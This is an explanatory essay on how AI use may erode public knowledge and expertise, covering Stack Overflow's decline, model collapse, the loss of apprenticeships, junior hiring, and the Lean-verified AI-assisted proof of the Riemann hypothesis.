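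*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects the problem to Rogers' paradox, from research on cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but in a changing world, a population full of copiers ends up with outdated answers and does no better than one in which nobody copies. People can avoid this by copying first, then learning for themselves when the copied answer fails. The same approach could work for people who use AI, as long as they notice when its answer has failed. They will often notice when a program crashes, but they can easily miss a wrong diagnosis if the patient recovers anyway or never comes back.

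### Testing the model

The most useful measure is how much people contribute to what others can learn, rather than how well they do their own work, which may improve even while general knowledge declines, as happened at first in the example. Kallel and El Louadi suggest counting things such as contributions to shared repositories, public explanations and new documentation, before and after different groups get AI. They would also separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, because they expect collapse to come mainly from those who stop.

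On their account, the mechanism would be seriously in doubt if heavy use of AI didn't reduce people's contributions to shared knowledge, or if machines added as much general knowledge as people stopped adding. The hardest part of testing this would be working out where people's reasoning had gone. If programmers stop answering questions on a public forum, they may have stopped working through hard problems, or they may be doing it in private chats and company documents that researchers can't see.

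## Is the public record of human problem-solving shrinking?

In September 2026 programmers asked about 970 new questions on Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's questions in public, down from about 109,000 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a report on these counts by the German trade site KIberblick, points out that the decline began long before ChatGPT. The number of new questions per month peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and had fallen by nearly half by the time ChatGPT came out.

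*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, to find out how much of the later decline ChatGPT caused. Two sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, served programmers in countries where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

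Activity on the five sites had moved in similar ways before ChatGPT. Six months after its release, posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) had fallen about 25% relative to the other sites, and the average fall over the six months was 15%. The true effect was probably larger, because some users of the other sites must have turned to ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by only about 10% on average, which chance could just about explain, so in those early months people seem to have cut back more on answering than on asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that experts had less reason to answer because fewer people were there to notice.

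Nobody can extend this comparison to 2026, because people in Russia and China now have good language models and the models are good at mathematics. Later figures are therefore simple counts, which other events also affected. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns that a strike by the site's moderators in 2023 makes the decline hard to attribute to AI alone. Many users blame the site's harsh treatment of beginners.

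The timing still suggests that AI was the main cause. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, the yearly total fell from 2.18 million questions in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, a drop of 39% in six years. It then fell by 92% in three years, to about 109,000 in 2025. An unfriendly culture could explain the first decline, but it is hard to see why its effect would suddenly grow so much. The real decline is probably slightly steeper, because the counts leave out deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

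### Easy questions and hard ones

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found few signs that the decline in programmers' posts was limited to questions the site had already answered, whose loss would have done little harm to the public record. Readers' votes on new posts hardly changed, which suggests that the average quality hadn't either. Posts fell by about 22% among people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before, by 15% among experts with more than 100 earlier posts, and by only 8% among first-time posters. Duplicate questions made up only about 3% of posts.

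But votes don't measure difficulty well, and the data ended in May 2023. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until November 2025 and used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The easy questions that disappeared were mostly on common topics, which appeared most often in language models' training data.

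The ratings are rough. The researchers had four trained people rate 324 questions to check the model's judgement, and all four agreed on only 124. A second measure, the complexity of the code in the questions, also rose, but only to about 5% above its earlier trend. Still, other research has found a similar pattern. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which Simin Li and a colleague named Sharma found that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

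Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. Advanced questions do make up a larger share of the total than before, but the total has fallen so much that people are asking far fewer of them in public. If the shares for Python held across the whole site, people asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025. Some of that drop would have happened without AI. Han and colleagues estimate that total volume had fallen to about 80% below its earlier trend. If the share of advanced questions would otherwise have stayed at 15%, their number was about 28% below trend.

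### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has changed much less. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that don't. After ChatGPT's release, the similar articles, which it could replace, lost views relative to the others. They also seemed to get fewer edits, especially the newer ones, but that result was inconclusive.

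An earlier study, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), compared Wikipedia activity in six languages spoken mainly in countries with access to ChatGPT to activity in six spoken mainly where it was unavailable or banned. Page views may have grown less in the first group, but the study found no sign of an effect on edits or the number of editors. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia later fell by 8% in a year, although total visits rose because automated programs were collecting more of its pages.

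The effect of language models on editors is less clear. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of 25 years of the English Wikipedia, describes research on participation as mixed. The models make it easier for new editors to start, but they also raise the standard of contributions.

The two sites probably differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. Programmers post questions because they are stuck, and the public record is a by-product, so a chatbot that can answer them removes their reason to post. Wikipedia editors usually write down what they already know for other people, so a chatbot that answers the editors' own questions changes little. Chatbots may harm Wikipedia more slowly. Editors start out as readers, so if people get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot without visiting the site, fewer of them will start editing. Lyu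 and colleagues also expect contributors to react more slowly than readers.

### Has the reasoning moved somewhere else?

These counts don't show that people reason less. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may just have moved their reasoning to private chats and company records.

Stack Overflow's managers favour a version of this explanation. The company's head of community wrote, in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026), that people were mistaking a change in how programmers reach knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited less often for simple questions, but 16% said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers.

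This is a fair defence of the archive, which still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But it can't help with a bug in software released last month, and the site now gets fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, too few to keep up.

There is some evidence that people are still working but have withdrawn from public discussion. Han and colleagues cite research that found Reddit, where people mostly go to socialise, didn't decline as Stack Overflow did, so programmers haven't simply abandoned online communities. *Coding Alone?* followed individual users of GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. It found that how much a person produced became less closely linked to how much they took part in public reviews and comments. Contacts with new people and other projects also declined, though more moderately. But these findings can't show who did the reasoning, because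 an AI may have written much of the code.

Even if people reason as much as before, where they do it matters. Anyone can read a thread on Stack Overflow, and a reader who finds a mistake can vote the answer down or add a comment. KIberblick gives the example of a comment warning that a solution stops working from version 3. In a private chat, only the user is likely to notice a mistake, and correcting it helps nobody else. Five colleagues may each ask an agent the same question and get slightly different answers without knowing that the answers differ.

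Company records are somewhere in between. Colleagues can find an old solution and fix it, and Stack Overflow now sells companies a product, Stack Internal, that collects such knowledge for their experts to validate. This preserves the knowledge for staff, but students and programmers at other firms can't see it. In the economists' terms, one large community has split into many small ones, each with a lower aggregation capacity.

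The AI companies are the exception, since they may be able to learn from millions of private conversations. If they do, everyone who uses the next model could benefit from a solution that one person found. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this turns a public resource into a private database and gives the leading company an advantage. Users of the next model also can't read the discussion that led to the solution or see who disagreed.

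Researchers can't tell from even a steep fall in the number of public questions whether human problem-solving is declining or moving out of public view. They would need private records, such as companies' internal documentation from before and after they adopted AI. They would also need samples of conversations with AI, to find out how often users work on a problem with the machine and how often they hand it over.

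Researchers could also follow a newly released piece of software. If knowledge has only moved, then once some programmers have solved the software's common bugs, others should find the solutions about as quickly as they did when programmers relied on public forums. If knowledge is being lost, programmers or their agents will keep solving the same bugs from scratch. This test wouldn't show whether the programmers understand the solutions.

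### When models learn from machine-written text

Language models learned much of their programming ability from sites like Stack Overflow. If people write less and machines write more, later models will learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models degrade when each one trains on the output of the last, an effect they called *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and the output becomes less varied.

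Rare knowledge can disappear when models learn from other models' writing, even if no model makes a mistake. If a word occurs on average once in every 10,000 words, and a model writes a 10,000-word text for its successor to learn from, the chance that the word never appears in that text is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor that learns only from this text never learns the word and can't pass it on. A common word is almost certain to survive. Knowledge of a rare disease or an unusual bug could be lost in the same way, which is a problem because people most need help with those.

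Mixing in human text slows the loss and then stops it. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Nam Le trained chains of models on different mixtures. Some chains used a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, trained first on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Others used OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on a large amount of text, and returned to that original model at the start of every generation. The table shows the percentage of rare words from the first training text that remained at the end.

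| Human text in each generation | Simple model, after 12 generations | OPT-125m, after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if developers add new machine-written text to the old human text instead of replacing it. The simple model also kept all of its rare words when it trained on the text from all earlier generations. The worst outcome is therefore unlikely, because AI companies have no reason to throw away the text they already have. In 2026 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that much of the research on collapse rests on unrealistic assumptions. It is also somewhat reassuring that models became much better at programming while people were leaving Stack Overflow.

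Selecting the best machine-written text may not help, though, if "best" means most plausible. When OPT-125m trained on the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability, it kept only 5% of the rare words, compared with 57% when it trained on a random half. It does help to check the text against something outside the model, such as a test that shows whether a program works.

A model also can't learn what has changed from old text. Le invented 2,000 people who each lived in one of 50 cities and sometimes moved. In the fastest-changing version, 40% of them moved between one generation and the next. Models that built on their predecessors, with 30% of their training text fresh, gave an old address for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% for models that trained only on fresh text. These are tiny models in an artificial world, but it seems important to distinguish rare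 knowledge that stays true, which an archive can protect, from facts that change, which someone has to find out again.

### Who keeps finding things out?

That work takes time and effort, and people can avoid it by asking a model. Le's November 2026 paper also contains a mathematical model of what happens when they do. It is based on Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads because it takes little effort, until the population is no better off for it.

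Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and a person who finds it out for themselves spends effort c, measured in the same units, for a net gain of 1 − c. A person who asks the AI spends no effort and is right with probability a, so their average gain is a. Both then write down what they believe, and the next AI learns from what they wrote.

If the AI is right more often than 1 − c, asking pays better, so more people ask. Fewer people find things out, the next AI learns from staler text, and its accuracy falls. If the AI is right less often than 1 − c, people go back to finding out and its accuracy recovers. The process settles where the two choices pay the same:

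a = 1 − c.

If finding things out lowers a person's payoff by 0.3, the AI ends up right 70% of the time and everyone gets an average payoff of 0.7, the same as without AI. People benefit at first, while the AI still learns from a population that finds things out, but the gain disappears as more of them rely on it.

The equation also shows how much finding out has to continue. Let u be the chance that a fact changes between one AI and the next, and let f be the share of the training text that comes from people who found things out. If copying is otherwise perfect, the AI's accuracy settles where

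a = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)a].

Putting in a = 1 − c gives

f = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)).

With c = 0.3 and u = 0.05, f is about 12%. If machines write 30% of the training text, about 18% of people have to keep finding things out to maintain that share, rising to about 31% of people if machines write 60%.

Oddly, AI is therefore most reliable where people need it least. If finding out takes only 0.1 units of effort, many people still do it, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Where finding out takes a lot of effort, few people do it and the AI is right less often.

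The result that nobody gains depends on everyone having the same cost, but a specialist can often find something out much more easily than a beginner. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* also considers costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.3, with machines writing 30% of the text. People whose cost is below about 0.19 keep finding things out, and everyone else asks the AI, which is right 81% of the time. The average payoff rises from 0.70 without AI to 0.84 with it. All of the gain goes to the people who ask, who would have had higher costs to learn for themselves. Those who keep finding things out are no better or worse off than before.

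Accuracy still depends on how much effort it takes to find something out, but now what matters is the effort for a person who is undecided between asking the AI and finding out for themselves. This seems much closer to how Stack Overflow worked, with a minority of experts answering questions that many others read. But those experts had to post their answers, and Le's model assumes that everyone who learns something also writes it down for the next AI. If experts go on solving problems but keep the solutions private, the AI gets less new text than it would in the model.

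People can also do better by checking answers. If checking an answer costs 0.05, and people find out for themselves whenever it is wrong, the average payoff rises to 0.93, even if everyone's cost of finding out is 0.3. But checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than c(1 − c), or 0.21 here, and checking a program is more likely to meet that condition than checking a diagnosis.

Nobody has tested these predictions on real users, and the model assumes that only people find things out. That omission has become important, because an agent that runs a program to see whether it works is also finding something out, with almost no human effort. This may be why AI has kept getting better at programming without new public questions. Stack Overflow has opened a trial version of a site where agents share what they learn and verify solutions. A diagnostic agent can't test its answer this way, because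 it has to wait to see what happens to the patient.

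## Who trains the next experts when machines do the beginners' work?

The people who still find things out for themselves will eventually retire, and somebody has to train their successors. In law, finance, medicine and many other professions, most of that training happens at work. Junior lawyers review contracts and junior bankers fill in financial models, and they pick up tacit knowledge from the seniors who check their work. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) warn in *The training crisis* that AI is taking these training tasks from junior lawyers.

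### The apprenticeship bargain

A beginner can't usually buy this kind of training. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, gives the example of a novice who wants to learn from a master sushi chef. The simplest deal would be for the novice to pay up front, but the chef's knowledge is worth more than a novice could afford. A bank is unlikely to lend the money, because it can't repossess a skill if the novice stops paying. It is also hard to prove in court how much tacit knowledge the chef taught.

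So beginners provide cheap labour in exchange for training. Ide points to junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week, and to the consulting firm McKinsey, which accepts only 0.6% of applicants. People put up with these conditions partly for the prestige, but probably also because they learn a lot. Ide cites a 2026 study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues, who found that young engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as more experienced colleagues.

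The bargain also solves a problem for employers. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the worker after the training. A firm can take this risk if its trainees earn money for it while they learn. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. If AI can review the contract in minutes, clients will stop paying those fees, and the trainee will have little to offer in exchange for training.

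### Why who teaches whom matters

In Ide's model, automation could slow the spread of expertise even if every beginner still had a job. Everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with exactly that expert's skill. Experts need several novices to run a project, because machines can do only some of the routine tasks. The best experts therefore each pass their skill on to several people, while the weakest can't find novices at a wage they can afford, so they neither produce nor teach. Skill rises from one generation to the next, and this is the only source of growth.

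Suppose a small field has four novices and two experts, Ana with a skill of 10 and Ben with a skill of 4. A project needs four novices, and its output equals the skill of the expert who runs it. Ana hires all four novices and produces 10, while Ben has nobody to work with. The four novices become the next generation of experts, each with a skill of 10.

Now suppose machines take over half of the novices' tasks, so a project needs only two novices. Ana keeps two, and Ben hires the other two. Output immediately rises from 10 to 14, or more if the machines do the tasks better than novices did. All four novices still have jobs, but two of them learn from Ben, so the average skill of the next generation is 7 instead of 10.

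The two novices who lose their places with Ana would pay to keep them, since they would earn more later. But they have no money and can't borrow. If Ana's novices already work for nothing, the two can't offer to work for less either, because wages in Ide's model can't fall below zero. Ana gains from using the machines and has no reason to consider what the two novices lose.

In an example this small, the damage doesn't last. The two experts who learned from Ana can teach all of the next four novices, and output never falls below what it would have been without the machines. In Ide's full model, the slowdown is permanent because there is always someone better than Ana whose methods haven't spread yet. Ide assumes that skill has no upper limit and that a few experts are far better than the rest. In the long run, output is then multiplied in each period by

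(N − I)^θ.

Here N is the amount of routine work in a project, measured in novices, and I is the amount that machines do, so N − I is the number of novices each active expert teaches. The exponent θ, which is between 0 and 1, is higher if exceptional experts are more common.

If machines take over a further amount Δ of the routine work, output after t periods, relative to what it would otherwise have been, is

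(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt),

where m is the productivity of machines and h that of novices. The first factor is the gain from machines doing the tasks better. The second is the gain from experts like Ben, who can now produce. The third is the loss from the slower spread of the best methods, which starts at nothing and grows every period.

In Ide's illustration, each expert teaches 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. Output jumps by 68%, but its growth falls from about 30% per period to about 10%. The lead over the old path shrinks to 41% after one period and 19% after two, and disappears by the third. Ide discounts the future as if a period lasted ten years, so the reversal would take about thirty years. With these values, the total discounted income of present and future generations falls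 by at least 17%.

These numbers aren't estimates, and the assumption of unlimited skill seems doubtful in many fields. Ide defends it as a simple way to represent people drawing on an endless supply of ideas. If there is a limit to how well anyone can review a contract, automation would only delay the spread of the best methods. Once everyone had learned those methods, people would also get the benefit of the machines. The model is more worrying for fields where the best people keep finding better ways to work.

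### When experts can teach more people

Automation may also save Ana time. If the machines' work needs no checking, she can run two projects at once and employ all four novices again. Output then rises to 20, and the whole next generation learns from her.

But this only gets her back to teaching four people. If each novice takes up a fixed part of her day, any time she spends checking machines leaves less for novices. Ide finds that automation reduces the number of people the best experts teach whenever the times needed to supervise different tasks add up, or when the slowest task holds up the whole project. The best experts can teach more people than before only if machines are much more productive than novices and make the rest of the project quicker to supervise. A senior programmer who spends the day reviewing an agent's code probably doesn't have more time for beginners.

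Ide gives several other reasons why the effect could be harmless or even positive:

- Some junior tasks involve no useful contact with an expert. Automating those doesn't reduce learning.
- An expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better.
- Technology can create junior work. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic, but they also gave junior analysts data to clean and formulas to check.

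Because AI does all of these things at once, theory alone can't tell us whether it will slow the spread of expertise.

### When an apprenticeship stops paying

A firm could also stop training beginners altogether. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) study one expert and one novice to find out when this happens. AI makes the novice's early work less valuable, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive. In the paper's current version, the result depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

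A simplified version of the argument shows where this number comes from. Suppose a graduate produces H per year, and the expert keeps everything the novice produces during training. The novice can leave at any time, so the expert has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. If people discount the future at a rate r, a novice with T years of training left will stay only if they can't yet produce more than He^(−rT) per year on their own. A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of free labour, but the novice has to start it knowing less. The expert's total profit is

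H × T × e^(−rT),

which is highest when T = 1/r. The novice then starts with enough knowledge to produce H/e, or about 37% of a graduate's output. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, called this the "1/e rule", long before language models could do a trainee's work.

AI disrupts the arrangement if it can produce more than *H/e* by itself, because a novice who starts at that level is no use to the expert. The expert therefore has to give away more knowledge at the start and has less left to exchange for labour. If AI alone produces an amount *a*, training lasts only ln(*H/a*)/*r* years.

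Suppose people discount the future at 20% a year, so that training lasts five years without AI. If AI can do half of what a graduate does, training lasts about three and a half years and the expert's profit falls by 6%. If it can do four-fifths, training lasts just over a year and the profit falls by 51%. Once AI can do enough of a graduate's work, the profit no longer covers the expense of taking on an apprentice, and the apprenticeship disappears.

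If AI also makes graduates 50% more productive, the expert in the last case earns 37% more than before AI, although the ratio is only about 1.9. So training can be worthwhile below the threshold, but this is no longer guaranteed. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that a company could compare the output of a highly trained person using AI with the output of AI alone. This would be useful, but the result could change with every new model, while training takes years. A firm that expects AI to keep improving might stop hiring trainees well before training stops being worthwhile.

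### From worker to manager

In Garicano and Rayo's model, a trainee can accept low pay in return for training. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, consider firms so large that they wouldn't change what they automate if one worker offered to accept lower pay. Workers can also take their skills to any other firm in the industry. No firm therefore takes into account the full benefit of leaving tasks for people to learn from, which is another learning externality.

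In their model, people start as workers and learn by doing tasks. The wider the range of tasks people still do, the faster they all learn. Each worker eventually becomes a manager permanently. Managers use their skill to create new tasks, some of which go to beginners. AI can take over existing tasks, but it can also help managers create new ones.

If people can learn a lot on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the better one, workers learn quickly and put off becoming managers. This keeps skilled workers plentiful and their wages fairly low, so firms have less reason to automate. The workers eventually become very good managers, who create many new tasks. In the worse one, workers learn little and become managers almost immediately. The few remaining workers are expensive, so firms automate more, which leaves workers even less to learn from.

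Cheaper AI strengthens whichever state the economy is in. In the better state it speeds up learning, and in the worse one it can lead to what Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap, in which firms have automated all the entry-level work and nobody learns on the job. Firms make about the same profits either way, so they have little reason to avoid the trap, and workers bear most of the loss. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing the creation of new ones. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would discourage creating new tasks as well as automating existing ones.

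The model gives us good reason not to assume that AI must either help or harm careers, but we can't use it to determine which state a real economy is in. If people can't learn much on the job, there may be only one possible state, in which case cheaper AI gradually leads to full automation.

### What has happened to junior hiring

Employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap had been 15%. Experienced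 workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. In the human-capital trap, beginners become scarce and expensive, but pay didn't diverge the way employment did. This is only weak evidence against the trap, because the trap is a long-run state.

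Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of about 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its operations. Starting in early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar drop. Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do, which suggests that AI contributed to the decline.

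Part of the decline in junior jobs could be due to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 and to technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior jobs at adopting firms were unusually sensitive to interest rates. In the payroll data, the gap remained after Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

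But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. It shrinks when the researchers account for how much education an occupation requires, which could mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of work graduates do.

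Official bodies have been more sceptical. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank blames a cooling economy for most of the weakness in young people's employment, and that the OECD thinks the role of language models "appears to be limited". In May 2026, there were 7.5% fewer American advertisements for entry-level jobs on Indeed than a year earlier, and 14.7% more for senior jobs. However, employers surveyed that spring planned to hire a median of 5.6% more new graduates.

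AI probably explains some of the decline, because the decline is greatest where people use AI to replace work and at firms that have adopted it, but how much is still unclear. The timing is odd, since the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before AI could do much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. They add that the decline could be temporary if firms expected too much of AI. A temporary decline now seems less likely, because AI agents can do far more of this work than the chatbots of 2023 could.

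### Where do the missing juniors go?

These studies count jobs, but in Ide's model the spread of expertise depends on whom beginners learn from. A fall in junior hiring would do little harm if the best experts still taught as many people, and the harm could be serious even if total hiring didn't fall. Ide notes that the available evidence doesn't yet track where the affected juniors end up. According to anecdotal reports, some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. This would fit the model if the experts at those firms are less skilled, but nobody has shown that they are.

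Studies of other disruptions suggest that a worse first job can have lasting effects. In 2006 Paul Oyer found that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers later. In 2024 Jaime Arellano-Bover found that young Spaniards who started at larger firms later earned more, partly because they seemed to learn more there. Neither study was about automation, and large or prestigious employers offer advantages besides good mentors. To test Ide's mechanism, researchers would have to find out who supervised juniors at firms that had and hadn't automated, and follow those juniors for years.

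A recovery in junior hiring wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. In Catrinescu's model, firms cut junior jobs until 2027. After that, AI takes over more of the seniors' know-how, and firms give the seniors' work to cheaper juniors who use AI. Juniors rise from 58% of staff to 66% by 2035. But they can become experts only by practising on work that AI doesn't cover, which keeps shrinking. The dates depend heavily on how fast AI absorbs expert judgement, which Catrinescu calls the least certain part of the model. Still, the model shows why the number of junior jobs is a poor measure of how many future experts a profession is training.

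### Could AI be the mentor?

In all of these models, people learn from doing tasks or from working with a human expert. If AI could teach beginners what the best experts know, Ben's novices could learn Ana's methods without meeting her. Ide raises this possibility and mentions that AI could give beginners many examples and answer their questions whenever they need help. Teaching by AI would remove the main bottleneck in the model, because an AI mentor can teach any number of people at once.

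The best evidence that people can learn from AI tools is that customer-support workers kept some of their speed when their AI assistant failed. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, suggest that AI tools could let more people with suitable training do valuable work in fields such as health care, law and the skilled trades. If they are right, AI could open this work to beginners who would never have got a place with a leading expert.

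A letter in *The AI Expertise Paradox* (Issues in Science and Technology) makes the opposite prediction, that tools which help novices perform like experts also make them less likely to become experts. It adds that employers often promote people for early output, such as briefs written or patients treated, so a junior who takes time to learn properly may fall behind one who lets AI do the work. This seems a real danger even if AI is an excellent teacher, because juniors have little reason to ask for lessons when their firm pays for finished work.

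Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI could be a good tutor in principle, but that people mostly use it to get answers. The evidence is the author's own experience as a university professor, and some of the experiments on students were more encouraging. He also argues that customer support mostly involves finding existing answers, while experts have to deal with cases nobody has seen before. He cites an experiment in which management consultants who used AI did about 19 percentage points worse on a problem that the AI couldn't solve. That result shows overreliance, but not whether the consultants would have learned to solve such problems with a better AI teacher.

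How much an AI mentor can teach probably depends on how much of an expert's work is recorded. A support worker's chats show almost everything the worker did and how the customer reacted, while a law partner's files contain the final contract but often not the reasons for leaving a clause out. This may change as experts do more of their work through AI tools, because their corrections can become training data for the next model.

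The support assistant also learned from people who had become good at the job without it. If everyone learns from such an assistant and follows its advice, later versions will have fewer independent experts to copy. Machines would then have to find better methods themselves, which is hard in a field like law, where a dispute over a contract may not arise until years after the lawyers approve it.

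## Does it matter if machines know what people no longer understand?

Machines are already adding to mathematics faster than people can absorb the results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within a day others had confirmed that the proof was correct, but hardly anyone understood why it worked.

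### What the Riemann proof gave mathematicians

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians have the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

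Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a large body of code but no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At fifty pages a day, reading that much would take nearly fourteen years.

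The code is about 17 million lines of Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013. People or AI systems write each step of a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that the step follows from earlier ones. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand.

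The communities that develop Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof on 21 November. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe confirming four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people tried this and got the same result.
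- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared the two.
- The proof doesn't exploit a bug in the checking software. Several checkers by different programmers accepted it.

One of these checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had helped write the proof. The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever starts them, so his use of Claude Code does not make the check circular.

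In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) distinguish four parts of mathematical work. *Knowledge* is the results available to mathematicians, with the arguments and evidence for them. *Understanding* is grasping how the ideas depend on each other well enough to ask meaningful questions about them. *Making sense* is fitting whole bodies of results into the rest of mathematics, which can mean revising both. *Figuring out* is finding the concepts and questions that turn a confused subject into one that people can investigate.

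On 21 November mathematicians had the knowledge. They could explain publicly why they accepted the theorem, and they could use it. Many earlier papers had proved results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depended on that assumption.

They understood very little. Hadari and Koberda point out that it was a separate job to explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead. After months of guiding Claude, Alpöge presumably knew more about the strategy than anyone else. But according to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

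Making sense of the proof could take even longer. Hadari and Koberda give the example of hyperbolic geometry, whose discovery in the nineteenth century forced mathematicians to revise what they meant by geometry. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio. Someone will have to study it before anyone can tell whether it changes that field just as deeply or mostly combines existing ideas at enormous length.

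Riemann did some of the figuring out in 1859 when he linked the zeros to the primes. A more recent example is the seventeen-page handwritten letter in which Robert Langlands set out ideas that mathematicians are still exploring. Hadari and Koberda also count failed attempts and exploration that leaves no lasting mark as figuring out. The Lean code contains only the finished argument, so a student can't learn from it how Alpöge and Claude found the argument or what they tried first.

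### From a checked proof to an understood one

Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last, behind two arguments about fluid flow that people could at least read.

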